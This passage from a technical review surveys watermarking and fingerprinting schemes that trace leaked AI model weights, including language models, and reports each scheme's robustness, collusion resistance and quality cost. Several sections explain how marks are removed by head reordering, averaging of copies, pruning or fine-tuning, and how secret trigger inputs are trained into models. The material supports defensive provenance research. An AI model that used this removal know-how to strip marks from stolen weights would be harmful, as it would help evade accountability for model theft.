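The results for ordinary changes are much stronger than Fernandez and colleagues' result, which came from a single fine-tuned copy. In the 78 tests, only one place in one model was damaged, and the code corrected it. (The model was Llama 3.1 8B according to the text, but Llama 3.2 1B according to the table of results.) The mark survived even when the models were no longer useful. After fine-tuning on 100 million tokens, Llama 2 7B's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, fell from 61.7% to 27.6%, barely better than guessing.

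Scaling and matrix changes failed because the developer can cancel out the scaling before comparing columns, and can read the order of the heads from a set of weights that the matrix changes don't touch.

For Llama 3.2 3B, the larger of the two models in the reordering tests, an appendix lists 56 reordered places, but with the paper's settings the code can correct only 54. The main text says the attacks stayed within that limit, so 56 is probably a mistake.

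The most important result is in the last row of the table, from a test that Luan and colleagues present as an attempt to forge another customer's identifier. All 4 million attempts failed to do that, but every one removed the real identifier. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that "a determined adversary can remove the watermarks" with enough reordering.

Reordering every place does no more harm to the model than reordering one, so an attacker has no reason to stop at the code's limit. The code mainly protects against people who re-encode only part of the model, or who use only scaling and matrix changes. A computer can reorder 80 layers almost as easily as 16, so the extra layers in larger models add little protection, although Luan and colleagues argue that they will make those models harder to attack.

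The marks had little effect on the models' quality. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by no more than 0.001. The marks changed 0.13% of next-token predictions for Llama 2 7B and between 1% and 1.5% for most of the others, but 7.7% for Gemma 7B. Mathematically equivalent copies can therefore differ noticeably once a computer rounds the numbers, though Gemma's changed predictions were about as good as the original ones.

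### Putting a re-encoded copy back in order

In several papers from 2026, the developer instead reverses the re-encoding before looking for a mark. This can work well, but not for marks that consist of the order itself.

*Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (2026) deals with attackers who disguise a network's structure without changing what it does. In one set of tests on ResNet-18, an image classifier, every run recovered weights equivalent to the original's, though the units could be in a different order and, in some tests, scaled differently. Most white-box readers check fixed positions for the mark, so they may still fail on correctly recovered weights. When the attacker hadn't reordered or rescaled anything, the recovery made the marks visibly easier to read.

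*MeMark* (2026) had more success with spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. Reordering the units makes the secret key used to locate the mark point to the wrong ones. Matching the units with those in the original fixes this. Even when the researchers combined reordering with fine-tuning or with 90% pruning, no more than 3.1% of the mark's bits were wrong after matching. For an unrelated model, 53.1% were wrong after the same matching, about what guessing would give. Spiking networks are unusual, so the exact figures may not carry over to language models.

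Liu and colleagues report a similar result for language models. Their method fingerprints each customer's copy by making small, customer-specific changes to the attention weights. To read the fingerprint from a re-encoded copy, the developer first multiplies pairs of attention matrices whose product the re-encoding leaves unchanged, and uses these products to match each head in the leaked copy to its counterpart in the original. The developer can then reverse the rest of the re-encoding and subtract the original weights, which leaves the fingerprint.

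Liu and colleagues recovered complete identifiers from copies they had re-encoded in common ways. On a scale from 0 (change absent) to 1 (change fully present), the changes in a customer's copy measured at least 0.996 and all others at most 0.001. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a watermark that is also meant to survive re-encoding, because it is tied to quantities that re-encoding does not change.

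Liu and colleagues' marks can survive because they slightly change what the model computes. Putting the heads back in their original order undoes the attacker's reordering but leaves those changes in place. The same step would erase a mark stored in the order of the heads.

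## Experiments that change weight values

Marks made by slightly changing weight values can survive reordering, but they may make the model worse. Larger changes make the marks easier to read in a leaked copy and harder to disturb, but they damage the model more.

### A faint pattern across many weights

Several methods hide each bit of the mark in a large group of weights. Suppose a developer picks 10,000 weights with a typical size of 0.02 and secretly labels each one plus or minus. To store a 1, the developer adds 0.001 to every plus weight and subtracts 0.001 from every minus weight. To store a 0, the developer does the reverse.

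To read the bit, the developer adds up the plus weights and subtracts the minus weights. For a 1, the mark adds 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 to the total. The original weights mostly cancel out, and typically add or subtract only about √10,000 × 0.02 = 2. The total is therefore almost certainly positive, even though the mark changed each weight by only 5% of its typical size.

If fine-tuning then shifts every weight by about 0.005 in a random direction, five times as much as the mark did, these shifts also mostly cancel out and contribute only about 0.5. Pruning does more harm. Zeroing half the weights at random reduces the mark's contribution to 5 and that of the original weights only to about 1.4, so the bit is still readable, but less reliably.

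Real fine-tuning doesn't shift weights at random, so developers need experiments to find out how well a mark survives.

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) use this idea for what they call a forensic watermark. Their 128-bit message records when and where a layer of weights was in use, such as the data centre. An error-correcting code lengthens the message to 511 bits. The developer then adds a secret pattern for each bit to the same randomly chosen weights in one layer. Each pattern changes a weight by 6σ/√R, where σ measures how widely the layer's weights vary and R is the number of chosen weights, so a pattern that covers more weights can change each one less.

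Brown and colleagues also use a small sample of text to estimate the direction in which further training would first push the weights, and they adjust the mark to avoid that direction. The developer needs the secret patterns to read the mark, but not the original weights.

They assume that the thief is an outsider, not a customer, who has broken into a server that runs the model, can read the decrypted weights, and has to smuggle them out over the network. The developer could learn from the mark when and where the theft happened, but the mark would point to a customer only if no other customer used that server.

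Zhang, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *LineageMark*, also read each bit from a secret sum of weights. They want to credit everyone who works on a model as it passes from group to group, so one model collects several people's marks. They make each sum large enough that its bit can still be read after some later damage to the weights. They also repeat the mark in many tables of weights and combine the readings to decide each bit.

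### A code for 26 customers

Chen, Darvish Rohani and Koushanfar (2018), in *DeepMarks*, described what they believed was the first way to give every recipient of a neural network a different mark. They train the mark into the weights. Training normally works by reducing the "loss", a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. Chen and colleagues add a penalty to it:

L = L₀ + γ × MSE(f − Xw)

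Here L₀ is the ordinary loss, and w is a list of weights from the marked layer, averaged over its filters so that their order doesn't matter. Multiplying w by X, a secret table of random numbers, gives a list as long as f, the customer's fingerprint. MSE, the mean squared error, measures how far Xw is from f. Training pulls Xw towards f while L₀ keeps the model accurate. A larger γ gives a stronger mark but makes accuracy count for less. Chen and colleagues set γ to 0.1.

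They build the fingerprints from "basis vectors", which are patterns that the developer can measure separately. With 13 basis vectors in blocks of three, the code works like this:

1. The developer arranges the vectors in blocks so that every pair of vectors appears together in exactly one block. There are 13 × 12 / 2 = 78 pairs and each block contains three of them, so there are 78 / 3 = 26 blocks. Each customer gets one.
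2. In a customer's fingerprint, the three vectors in the block have a minus sign and the other ten have a plus sign.
3. When a copy leaks, the developer measures every vector. An unaltered copy gives −1 for the customer's three vectors and +1 for the rest.
4. If two customers average their copies, a vector still measures +1 only if it is in neither customer's block. The developer can therefore see which vectors the two blocks cover between them.

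If Alice has vectors 1, 2 and 5 and Bob has 1, 3 and 8, the average of their copies measures −1 for vector 1, 0 for vectors 2, 3, 5 and 8, and +1 for the other eight. Carol, who has 2, 3 and 6, must be innocent because vector 6 still measures +1. No other innocent customer fits these measurements either. To fit, all three of a customer's vectors would have to be in Alice's or Bob's block, so at least two would have to be in the same one. But no two customers' blocks share more than one vector.

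Three colluders can defeat this code. If Alice and Carol join Dave, who has blocks 8, 9 and 12, the three of them together hold all of Bob's blocks (1, 3 and 8), so Bob looks as guilty as they do.

With v basis vectors in blocks of k, the developer can fingerprint copies for v(v − 1) / (k(k − 1)) customers and identify up to k − 1 colluders, provided that a suitable arrangement exists. With 13 vectors in blocks of four, the developer could identify up to three colluders but would have only 13 fingerprints. With 79 vectors in blocks of three, the developer would have 1,027 fingerprints.

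This code seems to avoid the false accusations that Boneh and Shaw proved no code of zeros and ones can rule out. It can do so because Chen and colleagues make the stronger assumption that colluders will average their copies.

Chen and colleagues used two codes, one with 31 vectors in blocks of six, which serves 31 customers, and one with 13 vectors in blocks of four. With the larger code, they simulated 10,000 random groups of colluders for each group size. They identified every member of groups of up to five and accused nobody innocent, as the theory predicts. As the groups grew beyond five, the share of colluders they caught fell, eventually to 19%, and they began to accuse innocent customers.

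They also tried giving each of 30 customers a single vector. This worked against three colluders, but with seven, no threshold identified all seven without also flagging an innocent customer.

Both networks were small image classifiers, so the results may not carry over to language models. One recognised handwritten digits and the other sorted tiny photographs into ten categories.

### Marks tied to what re-encoding leaves unchanged

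In *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, Guo and colleagues at Lenovo put the mark in the embedding layer, the table that stores a list of numbers for each token. The developer makes a secret key for each customer and marks 50 rows of the table.

In each of those rows, the developer replaces 5 to 20 numbers. The developer finds the new numbers by solving a set of equations, so that the row, once rearranged by the customer's key, gives zero when multiplied by certain quantities from the first attention layer. Re-encoding doesn't change these quantities. The developer also shrinks the new numbers by a known factor so that they don't stand out, and reverses this when reading the mark.

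To trace a leaked copy, the developer first puts the table's columns back in their original order by comparing them with the unmarked model, then tries each customer's key. The right key should give results close to zero, so a row counts as a match if its result is closer to zero than at least 80% of the results from random keys. An innocent customer's key would match about 10 of the 50 rows by chance, and Guo and colleagues require 30 matches to name a customer. They calculate that if the rows match independently, the chance of wrongly naming any of 100,000 customers is 0.007%.

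Customers could compare their copies and look for rows that differ, so the developer also makes random changes to the other rows to hide the marked ones.

Liu and colleagues put their fingerprints in the attention weights. The developer trains 64 small sets of changes once, with four options for each of 16 positions, so that the sets work in any combination. Each customer's copy gets one option per position, so there are 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, possible copies. The developer chooses each customer's options using a code based on Tardos's and adds those changes to the original weights, without training a new model for each customer.

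DeepMarks, by contrast, needs extra training for every copy, although five passes through the training data were enough for the digit classifier.

### What the marks cost in quality

DeepMarks did not reduce the photograph classifier's accuracy, which was 91.85% before marking and 92.03% afterwards. The extra training probably explains the rise, since the same training without a mark gave 91.99%.

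The Lenovo mark had little effect on Llama 3 8B, whose average over ten tests was 65.6% without a mark and between 65.6% and 66.1% with one. Phi-3's average rose by more than a percentage point, but its score on MultiRC, a reading test, fell from 83% to less than 78%. The results for Gemma 2B are hard to interpret because, even without a mark, it scored 0.3% on a test with two possible answers, where guessing should get about half right. It probably answered in a form that the test couldn't grade.

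Liu and colleagues' marks had a clearer cost. They tested five mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. On average, the marked copies kept 96.9% of the original models' accuracy, but some lost much more:

| Model | Test | Accuracy without a mark | Accuracy with a mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | School mathematics | 92.7% | 90.6% |
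| Qwen3 30B | School mathematics | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | Reading comprehension | 63.8% | 67.3% |
| Moonlight 16B | Programming | 55.8% | 49.9% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Reading comprehension | 45.7% | 38.3% |

Liu and colleagues call the loss negligible, but it might matter to a customer who had licensed Moonlight to write code. The figures are averages over three marked copies, and some scores went up, so part of the difference may be noise.

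Zhang and colleagues found almost no change in the performance of OPT-125M, an old language model from Meta with 125 million weights. Its average score on three tests went from 47.51% to 47.50% after the first mark. But the model already scored close to chance on two of the tests, so those scores had little room to fall. Brown and colleagues give no figure for the quality of their marked model.

### How much fine-tuning the marks survive

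None of the inventors lost their mark to routine fine-tuning, but some of them didn't do much of it.

Chen and colleagues trained their marked classifiers further without the penalty and could still identify groups of up to five colluders. Guo and colleagues trained their marked models on up to 100,000 examples, with five passes through the data. For Llama 3, all 50 rows still matched after 50,000 examples, and at least 82% matched after 100,000. Among the models with customer marks, Gemma 2B had the lowest match rate, 64%, just above the 60% needed to name a customer.

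Some of the Gemma figures must be wrong, because in one case 100% of rows are in the top 1% of results but only 94% are in the top 10%. Guo and colleagues write that longer marks usually hold up better, but their table shows longer marks doing worse after the heaviest fine-tuning of Phi-3 and Llama 3.

Liu and colleagues could still read at least 98% of the positions after fine-tuning, but they trained for only 300 steps of two examples each, or 600 examples in total. A customer adapting a model to its own documents could easily use far more.

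Brown and colleagues used 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3% of the bits were wrong afterwards, and the error-correcting code recovered the whole message. They don't name the model they used here, but they tested other defences on versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights or fewer. Luan and colleagues used up to 100 million tokens, more than 80 times as many, to test reordered copies.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the point at which their mark fails. It survived three rounds of fine-tuning on medical, legal or mathematical texts without a single wrong bit. They then raised the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights:

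| Learning rate | Bits read correctly |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 100% |
| 0.00001 | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 90.6% |
| 0.001 | 81.3% |
| 0.01 | 78.1% |

The paper doesn't report how well the model worked after this treatment. A learning rate of 0.01 would normally wreck a language model, so the copy in the last row was probably useless. The row for 0.0001 matters more, since a model might well still work after training at that rate.

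Zhang and colleagues accept a mark if at least 75% of its bits are right, so by their standard it survived even the highest rate. That standard is reasonable for checking one person's claim to have worked on a model, but too lax for finding a leaker. Their marks have 32 bits, and a random 32-bit mark has about a 0.35% chance of matching in 24 or more places. A developer who checked a thousand customers would expect three or four innocent ones to match. In Zhang and colleagues' test, one of 200 wrong keys passed. A longer mark would solve this, and they read a 512-bit mark without errors.

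### Pruning and quantization

Pruning and quantization caused more failures:

| Mark | After pruning | What pruning did to the model | After quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Readable even with 99.99% of weights removed from the photograph classifier | Accuracy fell once more than 90% were gone | Not tested |
| Guo and colleagues | Almost always readable at 10%, less reliable at high ratios | Accuracy fell sharply beyond 30% | Always readable at 8 bits, and at 4 bits except in 16% of cases for Gemma 2B |
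| Liu and colleagues, read from the weights | Always readable, even with half the experts removed from the marked layers | Perplexity changed by at most 2.1% with up to a quarter removed | Always readable at 3 bits, and at 2 bits with two of three methods |
| Zhang and colleagues | All bits correct at 40%, but only 84% correct for one of four marks at 60% | Not reported | All bits correct at 8 bits, at least 90% at 4 bits |
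| Brown and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Pruning ruined the DeepMarks classifier well before it destroyed the mark. Guo and colleagues likewise argue that failures beyond 30% pruning don't matter because the model is no longer worth having. But they used only one kind of pruning, and a less damaging method might remove the mark and leave the model useful. Zhang and colleagues give no accuracy figures for their pruned models, so it's unclear whether a copy with 60% of its weights removed would still be worth stealing.

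Gemma's failures at 4 bits are more worrying in practice, because people routinely quantize models that far. A leaker could damage the mark without knowing it exists.

Liu and colleagues' results also depend on how the developer reads the mark. The developer can examine the weights, or give the model secret inputs and see which experts it uses. The second method becomes less reliable if somebody removes experts that the mark relies on. With a quarter of the experts removed from the marked layers, it read only 69% to 77% of the positions, but still picked the right customer out of 10,000 at least 90% of the time. With half removed, it picked the right customer between 12% and 73% of the time, depending on the model. The developer could still read the complete mark from the attention weights, because removing experts didn't affect the changes made there.

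Brown and colleagues call their forensic watermark "both effective and cheap". Computing it does take only a tenth of a second on one graphics processor, but the evidence that it is effective comes from light fine-tuning of a single marked layer. The rest of their paper is about thieves who compress a model heavily before sending it out, yet they don't test whether the mark survives compression. They also acknowledge that they didn't test deliberate attempts to remove it.

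### Averaged copies of language models

Guo and colleagues averaged up to eight customers' copies. With one choice of settings for Llama 3, they could still identify all eight, but the number they could identify varied with the settings, and tracing got harder as they averaged more copies.

Liu and colleagues tested much larger groups. The table shows the largest groups in which they identified every colluder in every trial:

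| Sets of changes the developer trains | 100 customers | 1,000 customers | 10,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (8 positions, 4 options) | 5 | 2 | None |
| 64 (16 positions, 4 options) | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| 192 (12 positions, 16 options) | 64 | 50 | 20 |

Liu and colleagues can catch eight colluders with 16 positions, whereas codes with a proven guarantee need thousands. Their method needs fewer because it measures how much of each set of changes a leaked copy contains. If three of eight colluders had the same option at some position, that option's changes show up at three-eighths of their normal strength. A code of zeros and ones gives the developer much less information.

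With more customers, more groups produce the same fractions, and when groups can't be told apart, the developer names nobody. The method also relies on the colluders taking a plain average. Liu and colleagues didn't test unequal mixtures, which would change the fractions.

### Tests by people other than the inventors

Almost all these results come from the people who invented the marks. Guo and colleagues compare their scheme with EmMark and the method of Fernandez and colleagues on seven kinds of damage, and in their table only their own scheme passes every test. At least one entry is doubtful. It lists EmMark, an ownership mark for quantized models, as resistant to fine-tuning.

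Zhang and colleagues found the opposite. After one ordinary round of fine-tuning on OPT-125M, they could read only 44% to 53% of EmMark's bits correctly, about what guessing would give. They were promoting a rival method, and such a small model may not have suited EmMark, but the result shows that findings can depend heavily on who runs the test.

They also tested ELLMark, another ownership mark. After the same round of fine-tuning, 84% to 88% of its bits were correct. But on a model that had been through the whole series of fine-tuning and marking, wrong keys matched 77% of the bits on average, compared with 80% for the correct keys. At their 75% threshold, 88% of wrong keys passed. A developer that used ELLMark this way as a recipient fingerprint would accuse most of its customers.

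The broadest independent test is older and covers only image classifiers. In *How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested eleven schemes, including DeepMarks, and were able to remove every one with a loss of at most five percentage points of accuracy.

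## Experiments with marks in a model's behaviour

Marks in the weights don't help if a stolen model runs behind a website, because the developer can't open the weight file. In *Traceable Black-Box Watermarks for Federated Learning*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) see this as the main practical problem with many earlier ways of tracing leakers.

The developer can still look for a mark in the model's behaviour by asking it secret questions that it was trained to answer in an unusual way, as in OML 1.0. Ordinary users will almost never ask these questions, so they are unlikely to notice the mark.

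To trace a leak this way, the developer has to teach each recipient's copy different answers.

Some methods need more than the text of the model's answers. *EverTracer* (2025) describes an ownership mark that the developer reads from the probabilities the model assigned to each token. Many commercial services give programmers these probabilities, but ordinary chat windows don't show them.

### A secret word for each user

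Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) built a simple recipient fingerprint for models that write computer code, described in *CLMTracing*. They train each copy to respond to ten secret inputs with a meaningless word chosen for one user, such as "giwhabbfne". The inputs are odd strings of characters that follow a fixed pattern. There are about 141 trillion possible ten-letter words, so the developer won't run out.

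All ten inputs worked in each of the three models tested, which had between 1.3 billion and 7 billion weights. After fine-tuning on either of two sets of programming examples, between five and ten still worked. One working input is enough to identify the user, because an unmarked model would practically never produce that word. Similar strings that didn't follow the pattern never triggered the word.

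The mark sometimes made the models worse. With the more durable version, StarCoder2, one of the larger models, did no worse on one programming test, but on another it solved 33.5% of problems at the first attempt, down from 37.4%. Zhang, He and colleagues warn that merging several models might weaken the mark.

A company that hosts a stolen model could block strings that look like gibberish. A developer can avoid this by using questions that look normal.

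### Thousands of ordinary-looking questions

In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues use everyday sentences as questions. The difficulty is choosing the answers. If the answer is a random word, the developer has to change the model a lot to make it follow an ordinary sentence. If it is the most natural word, every other model will give it too. They choose something in between:

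1. A language model writes the beginning of an ordinary sentence, 16 tokens long. This is the secret question.
2. The developer ranks the tokens that could come next by how likely the model thinks they are, and sets aside the top ones that together account for at least 80% of the probability.
3. The developer picks one of the next three tokens at random. This is the secret answer.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model to give that answer.

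For example, after "Documentation is often overlooked until the", a model might give "end" a probability of 50%, "last" 25% and "very" 10%. The developer skips these and picks from the next three most likely words, which might be "final", "project" and "moment". All three would make sense, but few models would choose any of them first.

This made a big difference when they put 1,024 pairs of questions and answers into Llama-3.1-8B:

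| Answers | Measures to protect quality | Average score on six tests | Pairs left after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Plausible but uncommon | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |
| Plausible but uncommon | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |

The protective measures include mixing in the model's own ordinary text during training and pulling the weights back towards their original values. They improve the model's score but make the pairs easier to forget.

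With these measures, Nasery and colleagues fitted 24,576 pairs into the model without a significant drop in quality. With random answers to ordinary questions, quality had dropped significantly beyond 256 pairs. When they started with 8,192 pairs, more than 60%, or about 4,900, survived fine-tuning on general instructions. A larger share survived when they started with 1,024 pairs, but that was only about 790 pairs.

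The developer needs so many pairs because each may work only once. Once the developer asks a secret question, the host may have a record of it, and if the developer uses the answer as evidence, other hosts can learn the question too. Any host that knows the question can block it. Nasery and colleagues therefore assume that every pair is spent after one test. They found that ten pairs could distinguish marked models from unmarked ones fairly well, so 24,576 pairs would be enough for more than 2,400 tests of that size.

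A host can also disturb the answers without meaning to, because many services add standing instructions to every question, for instance about tone. These instructions cut the share of working pairs from 99% to 55%, but 98.5% worked when the developer had included such instructions in the training.

Because the answers are plausible, an unrelated model will sometimes give one by chance. Nasery and colleagues assume that this happens at most a third of the time, since the developer picked each answer from three candidates. If the developer asks M questions and requires m matches, the chance of wrongly claiming an unrelated model is at most

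exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/3)²),

provided that m is more than M/3. With 1,024 questions, 401 matches keep this below one in a thousand. The rule is cautious, because most of the unrelated models they examined gave most of the secret answers a probability of less than 10%.

All this proves only ownership, as long as every copy contains the same pairs.

### Hosts that compare their answers

The developer can trace a leak by putting different pairs into each host's copy. But if no two hosts share a pair, colluding hosts can run their copies side by side and discard any answer that only one copy gives.

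Nasery and colleagues get around this by giving each pair to a random selection of hosts. Each host has the same chance, p, of receiving any particular pair. When a suspicious service gives a secret answer, every host that received that pair gets one point. After asking all the questions, the developer names the host with the most points.

In their tests, the developer had supplied 2,048 hosts and three of them colluded. When their copies disagreed, the colluders gave the most common answer, gave the rarest answer, or refused to answer. The researchers also worked out and tested the colluders' best possible strategy. With p set to 0.243, the developer almost always identified one of the three once there were more than 2,048 pairs in total, or about 500 in each copy.

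This works against colluders who refuse to answer when they disagree. The probability that all three have a given pair is 0.243³, or about 1.4%, so they share about 29 of the 2,048 pairs. Each colluder gets about 29 points, while an innocent host has only about seven of those pairs.

Larger groups are much harder to catch. The number of pairs that Nasery and colleagues can prove sufficient grows in proportion to

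2^K × K^(K+1) × log(N/δ),

where K is the number of colluders, N is the number of hosts and δ is the chance of failure that the developer accepts. Going from three colluders to four multiplies this by about 25. Adding hosts makes little difference. Tardos's code grows only with the square of the number of colluders.

Nasery and colleagues don't expect this to matter much, because a group of ten hosts would have to run ten models to answer each question. But hosts could also average their copies into one model, which would take no more computing power to run than a single copy. The collusion tests didn't test averaging between marked copies. In a separate test, the researchers averaged a marked copy with an unmarked version of Llama, and 61% of the pairs survived.

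A more basic weakness is that the tracing rule always identifies some host as the source of the leak. If it misses the colluders, that host is innocent. It would identify a host even if the service were running an unrelated model, so the developer must first establish that the model is its own.

### When the pairs don't survive

Other researchers got much worse results with the same kind of pairs. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, put 1,024 pairs into each of three chat models with between 1 billion and 8 billion weights. They then altered the models in common ways and checked five times whether they could still prove ownership:

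| Change | Combinations of model and change tested | Combinations in which the pairs passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization | 3 | 3 |
| 4-bit quantization | 3 | 1 |
| Pruning of 20% | 6 | 1 |
| Pruning of 50% | 6 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 18 | 1 |
| Short standing instructions | 9 | 2 |

This result differs from the finding that 77% of pairs survive fine-tuning partly because the two teams measured different things. Gloaguen and colleagues required at least 401 of the 1,024 answers to match, so a model could fail the test with hundreds of pairs still working. They also used longer answers and counted only exact matches, so a single changed word made an answer count as a failure. An unrelated model would hardly ever reproduce a long answer exactly, so requiring 401 matches is probably far too strict. Gloaguen and colleagues also fine-tuned the models somewhat harder, and they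 were promoting a rival method.

Even so, a developer can't assume that the pairs will survive routine changes.

### A slight bias in every French answer

Gloaguen and colleagues propose replacing the fixed pairs with a faint statistical pattern in all of a model's answers on one subject or in one language. They chose French. A secret key divides the model's vocabulary into "green" tokens (a quarter of the vocabulary) and "red" tokens, and the division changes with the preceding token. The developer trains the model to favour green tokens when it writes French and otherwise to behave as before.

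No single answer gives the mark away, but a slight preference becomes obvious over many answers. If a share g of n tokens is green, the developer calculates

z = (g − 0.25) / √(0.25 × 0.75 / n),

leaving aside a small correction. A model without the mark would have a z above 3.1 less than one time in a thousand. With 10,000 tokens, 26.4% green is already enough. Gloaguen and colleagues asked 1,000 questions in French and used up to 200 tokens of each answer, which they estimate would cost about 20 cents.

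The researchers detected the mark in every test after each change in the table above. It also survived fine-tuning on French conversations and an instruction to answer only in English. A program designed to erase such patterns by rewording the answers weakened the mark considerably, but the researchers could still detect it with about 50 questions. The unmarked models never tested positive.

The mark makes the models' answers in French worse. The models did almost as well as before on a French benchmark, but when GPT-5 mini graded their French answers out of ten, the average for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 6.9 to 4.8, and the smallest model's from 5.1 to 3.2. Gloaguen and colleagues say that a weaker bias would do less harm but require more questions.

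This is an ownership mark. They used it to decide whether a service was running their model, and didn't try to tell customers' copies apart.

### Pictures that carry the user's code

Every picture from an image generator can carry the mark, so the developer may not need access to the suspicious service. *WOUAF*, by Kim, Min and colleagues (2024), applied this to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that anyone can download. They wanted a site that distributes the model to be able to trace a harmful picture to the user who made it.

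When somebody downloads the model, the site assigns them a random 32-bit code. A small network turns the code into scaling factors, which the site applies to weights in the model's decoder, the part that produces the final picture. This takes less than a second and needs no new training. A second network, which stays with the site, reads the code from a picture.

Earlier versions of Stable Diffusion added a mark in a separate step, which users could switch off by deleting one line of code. With this method, the weights that generate the picture also add the mark. If a user leaked their copy, any pictures other people made with it would carry that user's code.

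Kim and colleagues report 99% accuracy in reading individual bits, with almost no effect on picture quality. If errors are independent, all 32 bits of a user's code will be right in only about 72% of pictures. The site therefore has to accept codes that are slightly wrong, and in one test the researchers required about 30 of the 32 bits to match.

The method can reliably distinguish fewer users than the number of possible codes suggests. Kim and colleagues say it can support about 4.3 billion users, one for each 32-bit code, but if every code were in use, a single wrong bit would point to another user. A longer code would leave more room for errors. Accuracy was still 99% with 64 bits, and with 128 bits it was 97% for the better version of the method.

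To test for false accusations, the researchers ran the reader on photographs and on pictures from unmarked models, then compared the codes it produced with a register of a million codes. None matched. This is surprisingly good, because about one picture in nine would match if the reader produced random codes. The codes were probably not random, so other kinds of picture might give a different result.

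Users could make the code harder to read by fine-tuning the decoder or by compressing the pictures heavily with another neural network, but both methods also made the pictures worse.

### Participants who train a model together

Researchers have studied collusion against black-box marks most closely in federated learning, where a central server combines the participants' work and sends them new copies of the model throughout training. The server can therefore put a different mark in each copy.

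Xu, Hu and colleagues reserve 1% of the weights for the mark, and the server leaves these out when it combines the participants' work. In their main tests, which had ten participants, the server taught each participant's copy a set response to a different handwritten digit, unrelated to the model's real task. To trace a leak, the server shows the suspect model all ten digits and identifies the participant whose digit gets the best results.

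This identified 99.58% of copies, or all but one of 240. Since the server always picks the best match, the one failure would have meant accusing an innocent participant. The marks also survived moderate pruning and 30 rounds of fine-tuning. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues didn't test this scheme, but they consider it inherently vulnerable to collusion.

Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2024), in *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing*, had already tried using a version of Tardos's code to resist collusion. They used a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with 100 participants. The server teaches each copy its own list of answers to the same 1,000 images of random noise. This is possible because a classifier has to give some answer even to noise.

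If Alice's copy outputs 7 for the first image and Bob's outputs 2, a suspect model that outputs 7 raises Alice's score and lowers Bob's. One query therefore provides evidence about all 100 participants. The server keeps querying the model until somebody's score passes a threshold that limits the chance of a false accusation to one in a million.

With ordinary training, this failed badly. The table shows how often the server caught nobody, in 500 trials each:

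| What the leakers did to the copy | One leaker | Two colluders | Six colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, apart from averaging if there were several | 0% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned it | 84.2% | 87.6% | 100% |
| Pruned 80% of its units | 71.8% | 82.4% | 100% |

The model had apparently stored the secret answers in very few units, which averaging easily disrupted. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González fixed this with dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the model can't rely on just a few. The server then caught at least one colluder in every trial. Even against six colluders who also pruned the model, it needed 97 questions on average. A version that saved work by refreshing the marks less often needed 140.

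### Training the marks to survive averaging

When Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues developed BlackCATT in 2026, they found that dropout was not enough for larger networks. They tested two larger image classifiers, usually with 20 participants and 250 secret images. A model made by averaging two copies often gave an answer that neither copy had learned, which breaks the marking assumption.

BlackCATT is designed to make the assumption true. While marking a copy, the server averages it with copies belonging to several other participants, and trains it so that each average gives one of the two answers that the copies in it had learned. The server also adjusts the secret images to make them easier to learn.

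By the end of training, the server caught at least one member of every colluding pair. Against groups of five, it missed none with ResNet18, which sorted pictures into 100 categories, but missed 54% with VGG16, which sorted them into ten. Having more categories probably helped, because each answer then provides more information about who could have given it.

Participants who leaked an earlier copy were much more likely to escape:

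| Model | Training round of the leaked copy | Accuracy | Pairs missed | Groups of five missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 250 | 86.5% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG16 | 500 | 87.5% | 20% | 94% |
| VGG16 | 1,500 | 87.6% | 0% | 54% |
| ResNet18 | 250 | 68.9% | 72% | 100% |
| ResNet18 | 500 | 69.4% | 0% | 39% |
| ResNet18 | 1,500 | 70.2% | 0% | 0% |

A pair who stole the model after a sixth of the training would lose only about one percentage point of accuracy. The server missed such pairs partly because it had changed its secret images since then. With the images from round 250, it missed only 8% of the ResNet18 pairs but still 63% of the VGG16 pairs.

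Colluders can also build a model by taking whole layers at random from different copies. BlackCATT is designed to counter only averaging, but it still identified most of the colluders who did this. With 40 or 60 participants, the marks took longer to become reliable, but so did the model.

Colluders who pruned the averaged model and then fine-tuned it on their own data were harder to catch. The server was still likely to identify at least one member of groups of up to three with ten categories, and of up to four with 100. Heavier pruning let more colluders escape but made the model less accurate.

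The server made no false accusations in the main experiments, where the limit was again one in a million. Errors are too rare to measure at that limit, so the researchers raised it to 10% in separate tests. With one or two leakers, the server accused no innocent participants. With five, it accused an innocent participant in 1% of cases for 20 participants, 4.2% for 40 and 1% for 60. When the researchers tested 250 unrelated models that nobody had stolen, the server accused a participant for 8.4% of them, which is close to the limit.

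They did find a setting that caused more false accusations. When the server made all possible answers about equally common, it sometimes accused particular innocent participants, especially after colluders had pruned and retrained VGG16. The 2024 experiments used this setting, so their error limit of one in a million may not be reliable for other models.

BlackCATT has been tested only on image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues expect a model that generates text or images to need an extra component, such as a private classifier that turns its outputs into a fixed set of labels.

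## Leaked models and what could be traced

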